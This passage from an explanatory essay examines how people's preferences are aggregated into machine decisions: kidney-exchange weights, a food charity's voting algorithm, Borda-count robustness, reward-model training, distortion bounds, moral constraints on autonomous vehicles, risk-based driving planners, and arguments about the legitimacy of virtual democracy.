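According to the fitted model, about 91 percent of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank little over one who drank heavily. The first patient's weight is therefore almost ten times the second's. A patient chosen by exactly 90 percent would have nine times the weight, because 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9. Noothigattu and colleagues object to turning agreement into weights this way, because nearly everyone might agree on a choice even when the difference is small, such as between a patient who would gain 21 years of life and one who would gain 20.

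Freedman and colleagues share the doubt. The top patient type's weight is more than four times the second's, but they point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. To test whether the sizes of the weights affected the results, they replaced them with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, in the same order. The simulated exchange matched each type of patient about as often as before, so the order of the types accounts for nearly all of the effect.

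The sizes of the weights can still decide a particular case. Suppose one plan saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, and another saves patients of the second and third types. The first plan scores higher under the original weights, by 1.003 to 0.339, but the second scores higher under evenly spaced weights, by 1.997 to 1.993. The survey results can't be used to decide which is right, because no respondent compared one pair of patients with another.

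The objection would be much more serious if the software could use the weights to decide how many people to save. The seven lower weights add up to 0.48, so one patient of the top type would count for more than seven patients, one of each other type. Freedman and colleagues prevented this by giving the number of transplants priority over the weights. They chose this rule themselves because their survey respondents had never compared different numbers of patients.

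Freedman and colleagues also advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Their respondents were not a representative sample and may not have known the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They want doctors, patients, donors and hospital staff to help set any weights used in practice.

### One set of weights for people who disagree

A single set of weights also hides disagreement. Some respondents chose the heavy drinker over the light one, but software that uses the pooled weights always breaks that tie in favour of the light drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) therefore fits a distribution of weights to the same survey. When a new patient and donor join the exchange, the software draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. This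 resembles choosing a random voter for each donor, and the weights don't represent the donor's own views.

Freedman measured success by the rank of each donation, which is 1 if the weights drawn for the donor place the recipient's type first among the eight and 8 if they place it last. Over 50 simulated runs, the median average rank was 3.24 with the random weights, 3.66 with the pooled weights and 4.06 when the software treated all patients equally. All three methods matched about 62 percent of patients. The comparison favours the random weights, however, because the ranks come from the same draws that only this method used to choose matches. A fairer test would have scored all three methods against the preferences of respondents whose answers the researchers had not used to fit the weights.

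Regardless of this measure, the less popular types of patient found a match more often under the random weights than under the pooled weights, though less often than under equal treatment.

### Language models and kidney patients

Dickerson and colleagues put the same 28 comparisons to language models from 2024 and 2025, running each model 30 times. Every model placed the same two patient types at the top and the same two at the bottom as the 289 people had, but the rankings differed in the middle. People mostly put age before drinking, but they ranked an otherwise healthy 70-year-old above a 30-year-old with a drinking habit and cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A hospital that relied on one of these models would apply a strict priority rule that the respondents, taken together, did not follow.

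In a second set of 14 comparisons, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. About 17 percent of the human answers went against the majority in each case. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike most people, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependents. Reversing the order in which the patients were described changed its choice in 36 percent of the cases, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

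Rewording the coin-flip option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference to how reluctant most models were to choose it.

Further training helped the models predict human choices, but not when people would choose a coin flip. The researchers trained four smaller models on the first 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's last 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent correct, about the same as a simple decision tree. When the coin flip was available, it improved from 45 to 66 percent. But in most cases where the trained models predicted a coin flip, the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than three quarters of the actual coin flips.

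One probable reason is that the training examples described the patients but not the person choosing. If six people out of ten would choose a particular patient and four would flip a coin, a model that can't tell those people apart does best by always naming that patient. Further training of this kind pools people's answers, as the kidney weights do.

### Stakeholders as voters

Conitzer, a co-author of the kidney study, lists open questions about such systems in the talk *Social Choice for Moral AI*: who gets to vote, how to use experts' knowledge, and whether different countries should be free to reach their own tradeoffs. The kidney researchers surveyed whoever was available and left the question of who should vote for later. A food charity can answer that question more easily because its decisions affect a small group of people it can reach.

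412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit whose volunteers collect donated food and drive it to organisations such as food pantries and housing authorities. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer a long drive, but one further away may have waited longer for food. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the nonprofit for a year to design an algorithm for this choice. The voters were donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the nonprofit's staff, and each built a model of how they thought donations should be allocated.

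Each voter made about 100 comparisons. Each comparison gave the type of donation and seven features of two possible recipients, including the distance from the donor and the date of the last delivery. These answers are a far better basis for a model than the Moral Machine's 14 answers for more than 20 features. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same project, report that the resulting models predicted about 90 percent of comparisons correctly. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the available recipients, which may number in the hundreds, and the software combines the rankings by Borda count. It gives the charity's staff the resulting recommendations with explanations, which they can use in making the decision.

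Participants told Lee and colleagues that they were confident their models represented their beliefs. They trusted the finished algorithm and considered it fair. They also became more sympathetic to the organisation and more aware of what algorithms do. Building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions. In tests on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

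These findings are encouraging, but the people who judged the algorithm fair had spent months helping to design it, so their trust may come from taking part. Lee and colleagues argue that participation makes a policy more legitimate, but staff at a pantry that took no part would have less reason to trust the algorithm. The results on past donations also can't show how volunteers would have responded to different trips. Lee and colleagues add that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express, so a different procedure might have given the same person a different model.

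### Why the Borda count tolerates wrong predictions

If a model gets one comparison in ten wrong, its ranking of hundreds of recipients will contain many mistakes. Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule that would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

Kahng and colleagues use the Mallows model to describe errors in the software's predictions of voters' rankings. Each predicted ranking is a random variation on the voter's true ranking. Its probability is multiplied by a fixed factor φ, between 0 and 1, for every pair it puts in the wrong order. Statisticians normally use this model for voters who all perceive a single true ranking imperfectly, but here each voter has a separate true ranking.

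Under this model, the software makes more mistakes between neighbours in a ranking than between recipients that are far apart, where mistakes are rare. If φ is 3/7, for example, it orders two neighbours correctly 70 percent of the time and two recipients ten places apart correctly 99.9 percent of the time. With eleven recipients, its accuracy over all pairs is about 88 percent, close to the figure for the food charity.

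This pattern can mislead any rule that relies on who wins each pair. Suppose 60 percent of a large group of voters rank *x* first and *y* second among the eleven recipients, while 40 percent rank *y* first and *x* last. A majority prefers *x* to *y* in the actual votes, so Copeland's rule selects *x*. But the software reverses the two on 30 percent of the first group's ballots and on almost none of the second group's. Only 42 percent then prefer *x* in the predicted votes, so Copeland's rule selects *y*. The Borda count selects *y* both times because it takes into account the ten positions between the two recipients on the second group's ballots, and a small shift in a recipient's position changes its score only a little.

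Kahng and colleagues prove more generally that if two recipients' average Borda scores on the true rankings differ by a large enough margin, the chance that the Borda count on the predicted rankings reverses them is at most εⁿ, where *n* is the number of voters. If ε is one half and there are 20 voters, the chance is below one in a million. The designers can choose any positive ε, but the required margin grows as ε gets smaller and as the predictions become less accurate. Kahng and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee holds for Copeland's rule or for any other rule that follows the majority's ordering whenever the majorities form no cycle.

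The theorem assumes that the software's mistakes about different voters are independent. If the seven features omit something that every voter cares about, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator, all the models will make the same mistake, and combining the voters' scores won't cancel it out. Robustness is also only one reason to choose a voting rule. In the example, someone who believes in majority rule would say that *x* should win and that the Borda count consistently picks the wrong option.

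### How preference training counts votes

In preference training, people compare two of a language model's answers to the same question. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers that score higher. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) describes this as a collective decision by sample, in which the evaluators' judgments on some questions represent what the whole population wants on all questions.

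The usual formula sets the chance that a person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))), where *r* is the score. This is equivalent to the formula from the kidney study, with *p* = e^*r*. It assumes that everyone shares the same scores and that their choices differ only by chance. If the developers recorded who the evaluators were, they could let the scores vary from group to group. Without that information, the reward model has to fit a single set of scores to people who disagree.

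The result is a Borda count, at least when every pair of answers appears equally often:

1. If an answer has won more comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. If it has won fewer, lowering the score does. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins.
2. All the answers face the same opponents, so one with a higher score has more predicted wins than one with a lower score.
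3. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the actual wins, and an answer's Borda score is the number of times that people preferred it to another answer.

The kidney weights follow this pattern too, since both columns of the earlier table put the eight types in the same order.

Pooling voters' comparisons can reverse a majority's preference. Of the nine voters from the first section, four rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, three rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. If we pool their comparisons and fit one set of scores, *b* gets 0.77, *a* gets 0.15 and *c* gets 0, so *a* ranks above *c* even though five of the nine voters prefer *c* to *a*.

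| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| *b* over *c* | 78% | 68% |
| *b* over *a* | 56% | 65% |
| *a* over *c* | 44% | 54% |

Five of the nine voters prefer *c* to *a*, but the fitted scores put *a* ahead. The predictions for *a* are too low against *b* and too high against *c*, and the two errors cancel. More data from the same voters would not correct this, because the scores already fit as well as a single set of scores can.

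The order can also depend on which answers the evaluators see. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines an answer's Borda score as the chance that a random person prefers it to a random opponent, where some opponents can be more likely than others. In the nine-voter example, each option is the opponent a third of the time, and *a* finishes above *c*. If *b* were the opponent only a tenth of the time, and *a* and *c* 45 percent of the time each, *c* would finish above *a*, winning 50 percent of its comparisons to *a*'s 47 percent. Developers therefore influence the result when they choose which answers to show, even if nobody's opinion changes.

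The same paper bounds the error in estimating these scores from a sample of people. Asking each person more questions reduces the bound only up to a point, after which only asking more people reduces it further. A few evaluators who answer thousands of questions each are therefore a poor substitute for a large sample, because their answers are weak evidence of how other people would answer.

### What comparisons cannot measure

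A comparison shows which of two answers someone prefers but not by how much, so a voting rule can select an option with much lower average utility than the best one. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the option the rule selects. A distortion of 2 means that the selected option always has at least half the average utility of the best one.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, calculate distortion for voters who make random errors of the kind that preference training assumes. Each voter values each option between 0 and 1. The chance that a voter prefers *x* to *y* is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the voter values *x*, and β is higher when choices are less random. Alipour and Goyal prove that, for a very large number of voters, the Borda count and Copeland's rule each have a distortion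 of at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), however many options there are.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit on distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 | 46% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5.1 | 20% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 10% |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent. Suppose 60 percent of voters value *x* at 0.3 and *y* at nothing, while the other 40 percent value *y* at 1 and *x* at nothing. The averages are 0.18 for *x* and 0.40 for *y*. If β is 1, people with mild preferences often vote against them, so the votes partly reflect how strongly people feel, and *y* wins with about 55 percent. If β is 10, nearly everyone votes for the option they prefer, even if the preference is mild, and *x* wins with 57 percent although its average value is less than half that of *y*.

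These limits are close to the best available. *Distortion of AI Alignment* had already shown that the Borda count's distortion can come close to β when β is large, but the upper limit in that paper grew with the square of β. Alipour and Goyal report that even rules that use chance can't bring distortion below half of the new limit if they meet a mild condition on options that lose to all others. One such rule, maximal lotteries, reaches half of the limit.

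Rules that use only first choices do much worse. With 100 options and a β of 5, plurality can select an option whose average value is about 1/49 of the best option's. Following one randomly chosen voter can be worse still. Suppose 100 groups of equal size each have a favourite answer that is worthless to the others, and all of them value one further answer almost as highly as their favourite. That further answer is best for the population, but a random voter who always picks their favourite will choose an answer that only 1 percent of people value. Following a random voter treats minorities proportionally over many decisions, but it can lose nearly all of the available benefit.

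The guarantees depend on assumptions that a developer can't easily check. They require a value of 1 to mean the same for every voter, a comparison between people that Arrow refused to make. They also require everyone to have the same β, although some people choose consistently because they follow a rule, not because they care a great deal. Alipour and Goyal point to other research that avoids part of the problem by asking people for more than a ranking, such as stating how much they value some of the options or discussing the options first.

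## Constraining or replacing the vote with moral principles

In the designs described so far, an outcome wins if it does well enough in people's answers, but a designer may want some outcomes to lose however popular they are. Greene, Rossi and colleagues raised this problem in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016), a year before Noothigattu and colleagues presented their voting system. They considered groups of people and machines that make decisions together, and warned that relying only on combined preferences can lead to an outcome that follows no ethical principle.

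### Rules first, votes second

Greene and colleagues propose writing moral principles as constraints, much as engineers write safety limits into the software that schedules space missions. They describe three types:

- A **hard constraint** removes every option that violates it.
- A **soft constraint** counts against an option that violates it, but good enough consequences can outweigh the violation.
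- A **chance constraint** limits the probability of a violation. With a limit of 1 percent, a car could take a path with a 0.5 percent chance of hitting somebody, but not one with a 2 percent chance.

They also ask whether principles could enter the vote as the preferences of an extra "dummy" participant. Among 1.3 million voters, one such participant would have almost no influence, so a principle that must always hold has to be a constraint.

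Hard constraints can be too strong, however. A rule against killing anybody, one of Greene and colleagues' examples, excludes every scenario in which a person dies, so a car whose options all kill someone has no permitted action. A rule can also require something terrible, or give no guidance in an unforeseen situation. Greene and colleagues compare this with Aristotle's account of law, in which a good judge needs a sense of equity to correct and supplement the rules.

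Noothigattu and colleagues use the vote to fill such gaps. Their car consults the summary model only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't determine what to do. They suggest giving ethical principles the same priority, so that the car would use the vote only when the principles don't settle the dilemma either. Engineers could then add principles one at a time, and the car would always have an answer. Some fallback seems necessary because, as Slavkovik notes, virtually every moral theory fails to settle some dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues call adding principles the most important next step, but they haven't built this extension.

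Adding a rule can have side effects. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, swerve into the next lane or mount the pavement, and five voters rank these options.

| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Brake | Swerve | Pavement |
| 2 | Swerve | Pavement | Brake |

Under the Borda count, swerving wins with 7 points, against 6 for braking and 2 for the pavement. If a rule forbids driving on the pavement, only two options remain, and braking wins by three votes to two. The rule removes an option that nobody ranked first, but it reverses the order of the other two. If the software counted the votes first and then checked the winner against the rule, the car would swerve. The designers therefore have to decide whether to apply the rule before or after the vote, as well as what it forbids.

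This can't happen with the summary model, whose choices are stable when losing options disappear.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair compare public preferences with established moral theories, then use human rights to break ties. One such tie is whether a car should favour the young. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured them, but 61.1 percent of people in a survey that offered equal treatment chose it. A utilitarian would favour the young because they have more years to live, while a Kantian would forbid the distinction. The right not to suffer discrimination then breaks the tie in favour of equal treatment. Hölzer replies that human rights may rest on the same moral reasoning as the theories, so they may not add an independent reason. Human rights can also rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to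 choose.

### What German law removes

The German rule against distinguishing between people by personal features comes from a 2017 ethics commission, and Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving took it up. As Hölzer summarises it, the law sets three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

1. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If some harm is unavoidable, it must consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority.
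3. If harm to human life is unavoidable, it must not weight lives by personal characteristics.

The third requirement would remove four of the Moral Machine's nine factors: age, gender, fitness and social status. Noothigattu and colleagues' model would then have a single count of people instead of separate counts for doctors, athletes, elderly women and so on. It would still include the numbers of dogs and cats, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The last two probably meet the requirement because they describe a person's position and conduct.

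Designers would have to refit the models without the forbidden features rather than set their weights to zero. The total number of characters duplicates the separate counts, so setting weights to zero could erase one voter's concern for human life and leave another's intact. Refitting would also ease the shortage of data, because each voter's 14 answers would have to determine only five weights.

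The second requirement is harder to combine with a weighted sum. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, the summary model gave −1.5 for each person who dies and −0.25 for each dog. A car with those weights would kill one person to save seven dogs. To give human life priority, the software would have to compare the number of people who would die under each option first, and consider animals only if those numbers are equal.

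### What cars on the road do

A United Nations regulation that is binding in the European Union goes further than the German law. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person stays ready to take over. In practice the software has to handle an emergency itself, because a request to take over moments before a crash is useless. According to Hölzer, the regulation allows the car to swerve only under three conditions:

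- Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and for other road users.
- It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

A car that meets the second condition will never swerve into one pedestrian to save five. The condition rules out the option that most visitors to the Moral Machine would have chosen, which leaves only one option and no need for a vote.

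Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he writes in a personal capacity. He argues that braking should be the default in any crash, mainly because the results of swerving are uncertain. The car may not have detected everyone nearby, and if it leaves the road it may roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking still favours the people beside the car over those ahead of it, but it is close to always staying on course, which was the most popular impartial rule in a survey by Paulo and colleagues.

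Current cars couldn't apply most of the survey's weights because they can't recognise the traits being weighted, such as whether someone is a doctor. Hölzer writes that today's systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always determine how many people are present. He describes no manufacturer that uses polled moral weights, but his article is a book review, not an audit of the industry, so this is weak evidence about any particular company.

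Removing these weights doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and a detection program may perform worse for groups that are rare in its training data. A car can therefore put some people at greater risk without anyone intending it.

### Dividing risk among road users

Principles can also replace the vote entirely. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present driving software that works with everyone's risk of injury instead of choosing between victims. It repeats four steps throughout a journey:

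1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available.
3. It calculates a cost for each remaining path.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost.

The second step is a constraint with a built-in exception, so the car always has something to do.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes that person's velocity. If road users A and B have masses *m* and speeds *v* and collide at an angle α, the change for A is

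Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,425 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 38 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. A formula fitted to American crash records converts these figures into an estimate of harm, with one version for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, gender and other personal characteristics.

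A path's total cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no valid path is available, only risk counts. The risk part is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where the *w* terms are weights and the others represent four principles:

- **J_B** is the average risk to all road users, which a utilitarian would minimise.
- **J_E** is the average difference in risk between two road users, which promotes equality.
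- **J_M** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It comes from Rawls's concern for whoever is worst off.
- **J_R** reduces the car's concern for people who are responsible for the danger. It multiplies each person's risk by their degree of responsibility, which is always below 1, and adds up the results. Someone who breaks a traffic rule has some responsibility, and drivers always have a little because their vehicles endanger others.

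The first two principles can conflict. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. The table gives the risks in thousandths, with the first two weights both set to 1 and everything else the same on both paths.

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
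| Leave a wide gap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Passing close creates less risk overall, but almost all of it falls on the cyclist. The software leaves a wide gap.

Equal weights can also have a perverse result. The sum is 5.3 when the three risks are 0, 4 and 4, but only 4 when all three are 4. Software that minimizes the sum would raise one person's risk from 0 to 4 even though nobody else benefits. Giving equality at most half the weight of average risk would prevent this, but Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations.

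The responsibility formula also has a problem. Geisslinger and colleagues want to ensure that the software never seeks to endanger a responsible person for no benefit, but it can be rewarded for doing so because J_B is an average and J_R, as the 2022 text defines it, is a sum. With two road users, one of whom has a responsibility of 0.6, each extra unit of risk to that person adds 0.5 through J_B and subtracts 0.6 through J_R. Dividing J_R by the number of road users, as for J_B, would remove this reward.

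Geisslinger and colleagues ran the software in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one but put other road users at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

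The accidents in the simulation are less encouraging, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) quantify the tradeoff in a later planner. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. One may suffer more in a collision, or may be less able to predict what the other will do, as when a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot. The earlier harm formula from Geisslinger and colleagues does depend on mass and on whether a person is inside a vehicle, but it doesn't consider how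 predictable the car is to other people. The 2026 paper's claim that Geisslinger and colleagues account for neither difference is therefore only half right.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested their planner in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with a selfish version, a version that minimised the average of the car's risk and other road users' risk lowered the others' risk by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. A purely altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger. Here too the other vehicles didn't react, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car.

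Neither planner uses a poll, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus" and plan to study users' preferences. People could therefore still vote on how much each principle should count.

### Do crash dilemmas misdescribe driving?

The risk planners support the objection that the Moral Machine's choices between certain deaths are unrealistic, since a car mostly chooses speeds and distances that slightly change many people's chances of injury. But they also show that whoever programs a car to pass a cyclist still has to make a moral decision about how much of the passenger's safety to give up for the cyclist's.

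Geisslinger and colleagues cite a European Commission expert group that treats dilemmas as a limiting case of managing risk, and their formula gives an answer in that case. Suppose a car can stay on course and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill one, and its passenger is safe either way, so every risk is 0 or 1. With equal weights and nobody responsible, the average risk and the average difference between people's risks add up to 1.19 for staying on course and 0.43 for swerving, so the software selects swerving. By choosing this formula, its designers settled whether the car should kill one person to save five, a question they never asked.

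Paulo and Kirchmair defend simplified dilemmas because they isolate a moral issue from everything else that happens in an accident. Hölzer answers that regulators also need to know how much moral weight a probability has and how to compare injuries of different severity. Judgments about cases where death is certain don't settle either question. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might still object to giving a cyclist a 1 percent risk of death to spare five drivers a 0.3 percent risk each, even though this reduces the expected number of deaths.

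Engineers can't avoid such judgments by leaving them out. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, but their harm score is the probability of an injury above a certain severity, so it treats death and a serious but survivable injury as equally bad. Dilemmas can help people decide which principles a car should follow, but their answers to questions about risks and injuries would be a better basis for the numbers it uses.

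### Letting moral theories vote

Other methods use votes from moral theories instead of people. Each theory's vote is weighted by the designers' credence in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be correct. The philosopher William MacAskill developed this idea for people who are unsure which theory is right. Kyle Bogosian applied it to machines, and Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman later did the same.

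Greene and colleagues had suggested a similar design, in which some components apply simple rules, others make limited calculations of costs and benefits, and the system weighs their verdicts. It could start with the rules and learn when to trust its calculations. They took the idea from brain research, which indicates that people produce both kinds of response and then judge which to trust.

Moral theories don't rate actions in a shared unit, so a machine can't simply multiply each theory's rating by the designers' credence in it and add up the results. Suppose the designers have 90 percent credence in a theory that counts only deaths, and 10 percent in one that treats killing as far worse than letting die. A machine can switch a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. The first theory rates switching as better by 4 lives, which contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in favor. If the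 second rates it as worse by 5, that contributes 0.5 against, and the machine switches the train. If the second rates it as worse by 500, that contributes 50 against, and the machine does nothing. Neither theory determines which number is right. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has a similar problem, because a possible harm of 0.5 adds 0.5 to its cost function if γ is 1 but only about 0.004 if γ is 8.

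Voting avoids this by using only each theory's ranking of the actions. Switching the train then wins by 90 percent to 10, whatever numbers the second theory uses. The drawback is that voting ignores how much the choice matters under each theory.

MacAskill favours a Borda count, but among theories, as among people, removing a losing option can then change the winner.

Designers could instead rescale the theories, for example by giving each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0. In the train case, switching would again win by 0.9 to 0.1. But the result can change if there is a third option, sending the train into a station where it will kill fifty people. Switching still scores 1 under the first theory, but doing nothing rises from 0 to 0.92 because five deaths are much better than fifty. If switching is still the worst option under the second theory and doing nothing the best, the totals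 are 0.93 for doing nothing and 0.90 for switching, so the machine now lets five people die because of an added option that neither theory ranks first.

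## Whether people's preferences can justify a machine's rule

A machine can predict and combine people's preferences perfectly and still act wrongly if there is no good reason to follow those preferences. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three reasons designers might give for following them: a crowd may judge better than any one person, people may be entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, and designers may prefer to leave the ethics to somebody else.

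### Do individual mistakes cancel out?

Conitzer and colleagues do not prove that individual moral mistakes cancel out when many people's views are combined, but Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows when this can happen.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing it. With three voters, all three are right in 21.6 percent of cases (0.6³) and exactly two are right in 43.2 percent (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is right in 64.8 percent of cases, slightly more often than a single voter, and this advantage grows with the number of voters.

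| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Of 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, about 61 are right on average. This number typically varies by about five, so it seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 98 percent of cases. With 1.3 million voters, as in the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, lowering each voter's accuracy from 51 to 49 percent changes the majority from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong.

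Real voters are not independent. If each of the 101 voters took their opinion from one of three newspapers, with about a third following each, and each newspaper was right 60 percent of the time, the majority would be right only 65 percent of the time, the same as with three independent voters.

Shared prejudice does more damage. Suppose that on four questions out of five, each voter is right 70 percent of the time, but the fifth touches a prejudice that everyone shares, and there each voter is right only 20 percent of the time. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time overall. But the majority is right about nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong about nearly all the rest, so it is right 80 percent of the time instead of 98, and adding voters doesn't help. On the questions that touch the prejudice, a randomly chosen voter would do better than the majority, since she would be right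 one time in five.

Voter models can make this worse. If the software fills gaps in one person's answers with other people's views, the predicted votes are less independent than real ones would be. The theorem is about majority votes, so it doesn't apply directly to the summary model, which averages weights.

### Does the argument need moral truths?

The jury theorem assumes that one answer is correct whatever the voters think. Baum points out that the crowd can't supply this standard, because it would be circular to call the crowd's views better on the grounds that the crowd prefers them. Somebody has to choose an ethical view beforehand to supply it. But if everyone is entitled to a say, designers shouldn't choose such a view for other people, so this argument for voting conflicts with the one based on the jury theorem.

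Designers could reply that a correct answer may exist even if they don't know it. They could test voters on cases where nobody doubts the answer and hope that the voters are as reliable elsewhere. But this test wouldn't detect a prejudice that nearly everyone shares, since nobody would question the answers the prejudice produced.

The standard could differ between cultures. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, counts any true moral claim as a moral fact and allows that its truth might depend on a culture's practices. In that case, voters from two cultures could give opposite answers and both be right. We could then learn little from a worldwide majority about what is right in either place.

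Robinson also questions whether crowds are wise about morality. If finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a vote would give us "folk morality", just as a vote on physics would give us folk physics. This is a better objection to voting on theories than to voting on cases, because people with false beliefs about motion can still catch a ball. But they have practised catching and can see when they miss, whereas hardly anyone has had to decide whom a car should kill, and voters see no outcome that would show they chose wrongly.

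A more modest version of the washing-out claim does not depend on moral truths. On this version, an answer is a mistake if the person who gave it would take it back on reflection. Participants in the kidney studies changed some of their answers between sessions, and some of those answers may be mistakes of this sort. Combining many answers can reduce the effect of such mistakes and give a more accurate record of what people think, but designers still need a reason to act on that record.

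### A vote that nobody cast

Fairness could be a reason to base a machine's rule on people's preferences. As long as ethicists disagree about a moral question, a programmer has no better claim than anyone else to settle it, and a fair procedure may give its result an authority that no single opinion has. Baum cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on superintelligent AI, who held in 2004 that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than other people on the design of such a system.

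Fairness and accuracy can require different ways of counting people's answers. In one of Robinson's examples, two friends disagree about whether the cinema is open, and each opinion is evidence about a fact. In another, one friend wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel, so they need a compromise because there is no fact to discover. Moral disagreements might call for either treatment. If designers learn that a third of their respondents misunderstood the survival chances of kidney patients, they should discount those answers when treating answers as evidence. Excluding them is harder to defend when the aim is to give each person an equal say, since elections don't exclude misinformed voters.

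Predicting a vote may not be fair even if voting is. Voters in an election know they are making a decision, and they can hear arguments beforehand, change their minds, and vote the other way next time. Visitors to the Moral Machine weren't asked whether their answers should bind anyone. Even if a pollster could predict an election perfectly, most of us would object to cancelling it. Robinson raises a similar doubt about machines that only predict what a fair procedure would produce, because their decisions might not rest on the right reasons.

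The best reply is that people sometimes let others vote for them. Baum describes proxy voting, in which someone who can't attend a meeting gives her vote to an associate she trusts. A model of a voter could also be her proxy if she had agreed to its use, could inspect it, and could withdraw it. The people who built their own models for the food charity came close to meeting these conditions.

The public could also hold a real vote to authorise the use of predicted ones, much as a legislature authorises an agency to write detailed rules. That vote would give the system some legitimacy. But the public could have authorised a written rule or a random choice in the same way, so this argument doesn't favour virtual democracy over other methods.

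Legitimacy is also different from acceptance, since people may accept an unjust rule. Awad and colleagues argued that ethicists' solutions would be useless if the public rejected them and refused to use self-driving cars, which is a good practical reason to find out what people think. But Robinson notes that no method of compromise can guarantee that everyone will accept the result. Deliberation may bring some people to agree and leave others better informed, but the designers would still need a way to handle the remaining disagreement.

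### From "people prefer" to "the machine ought"

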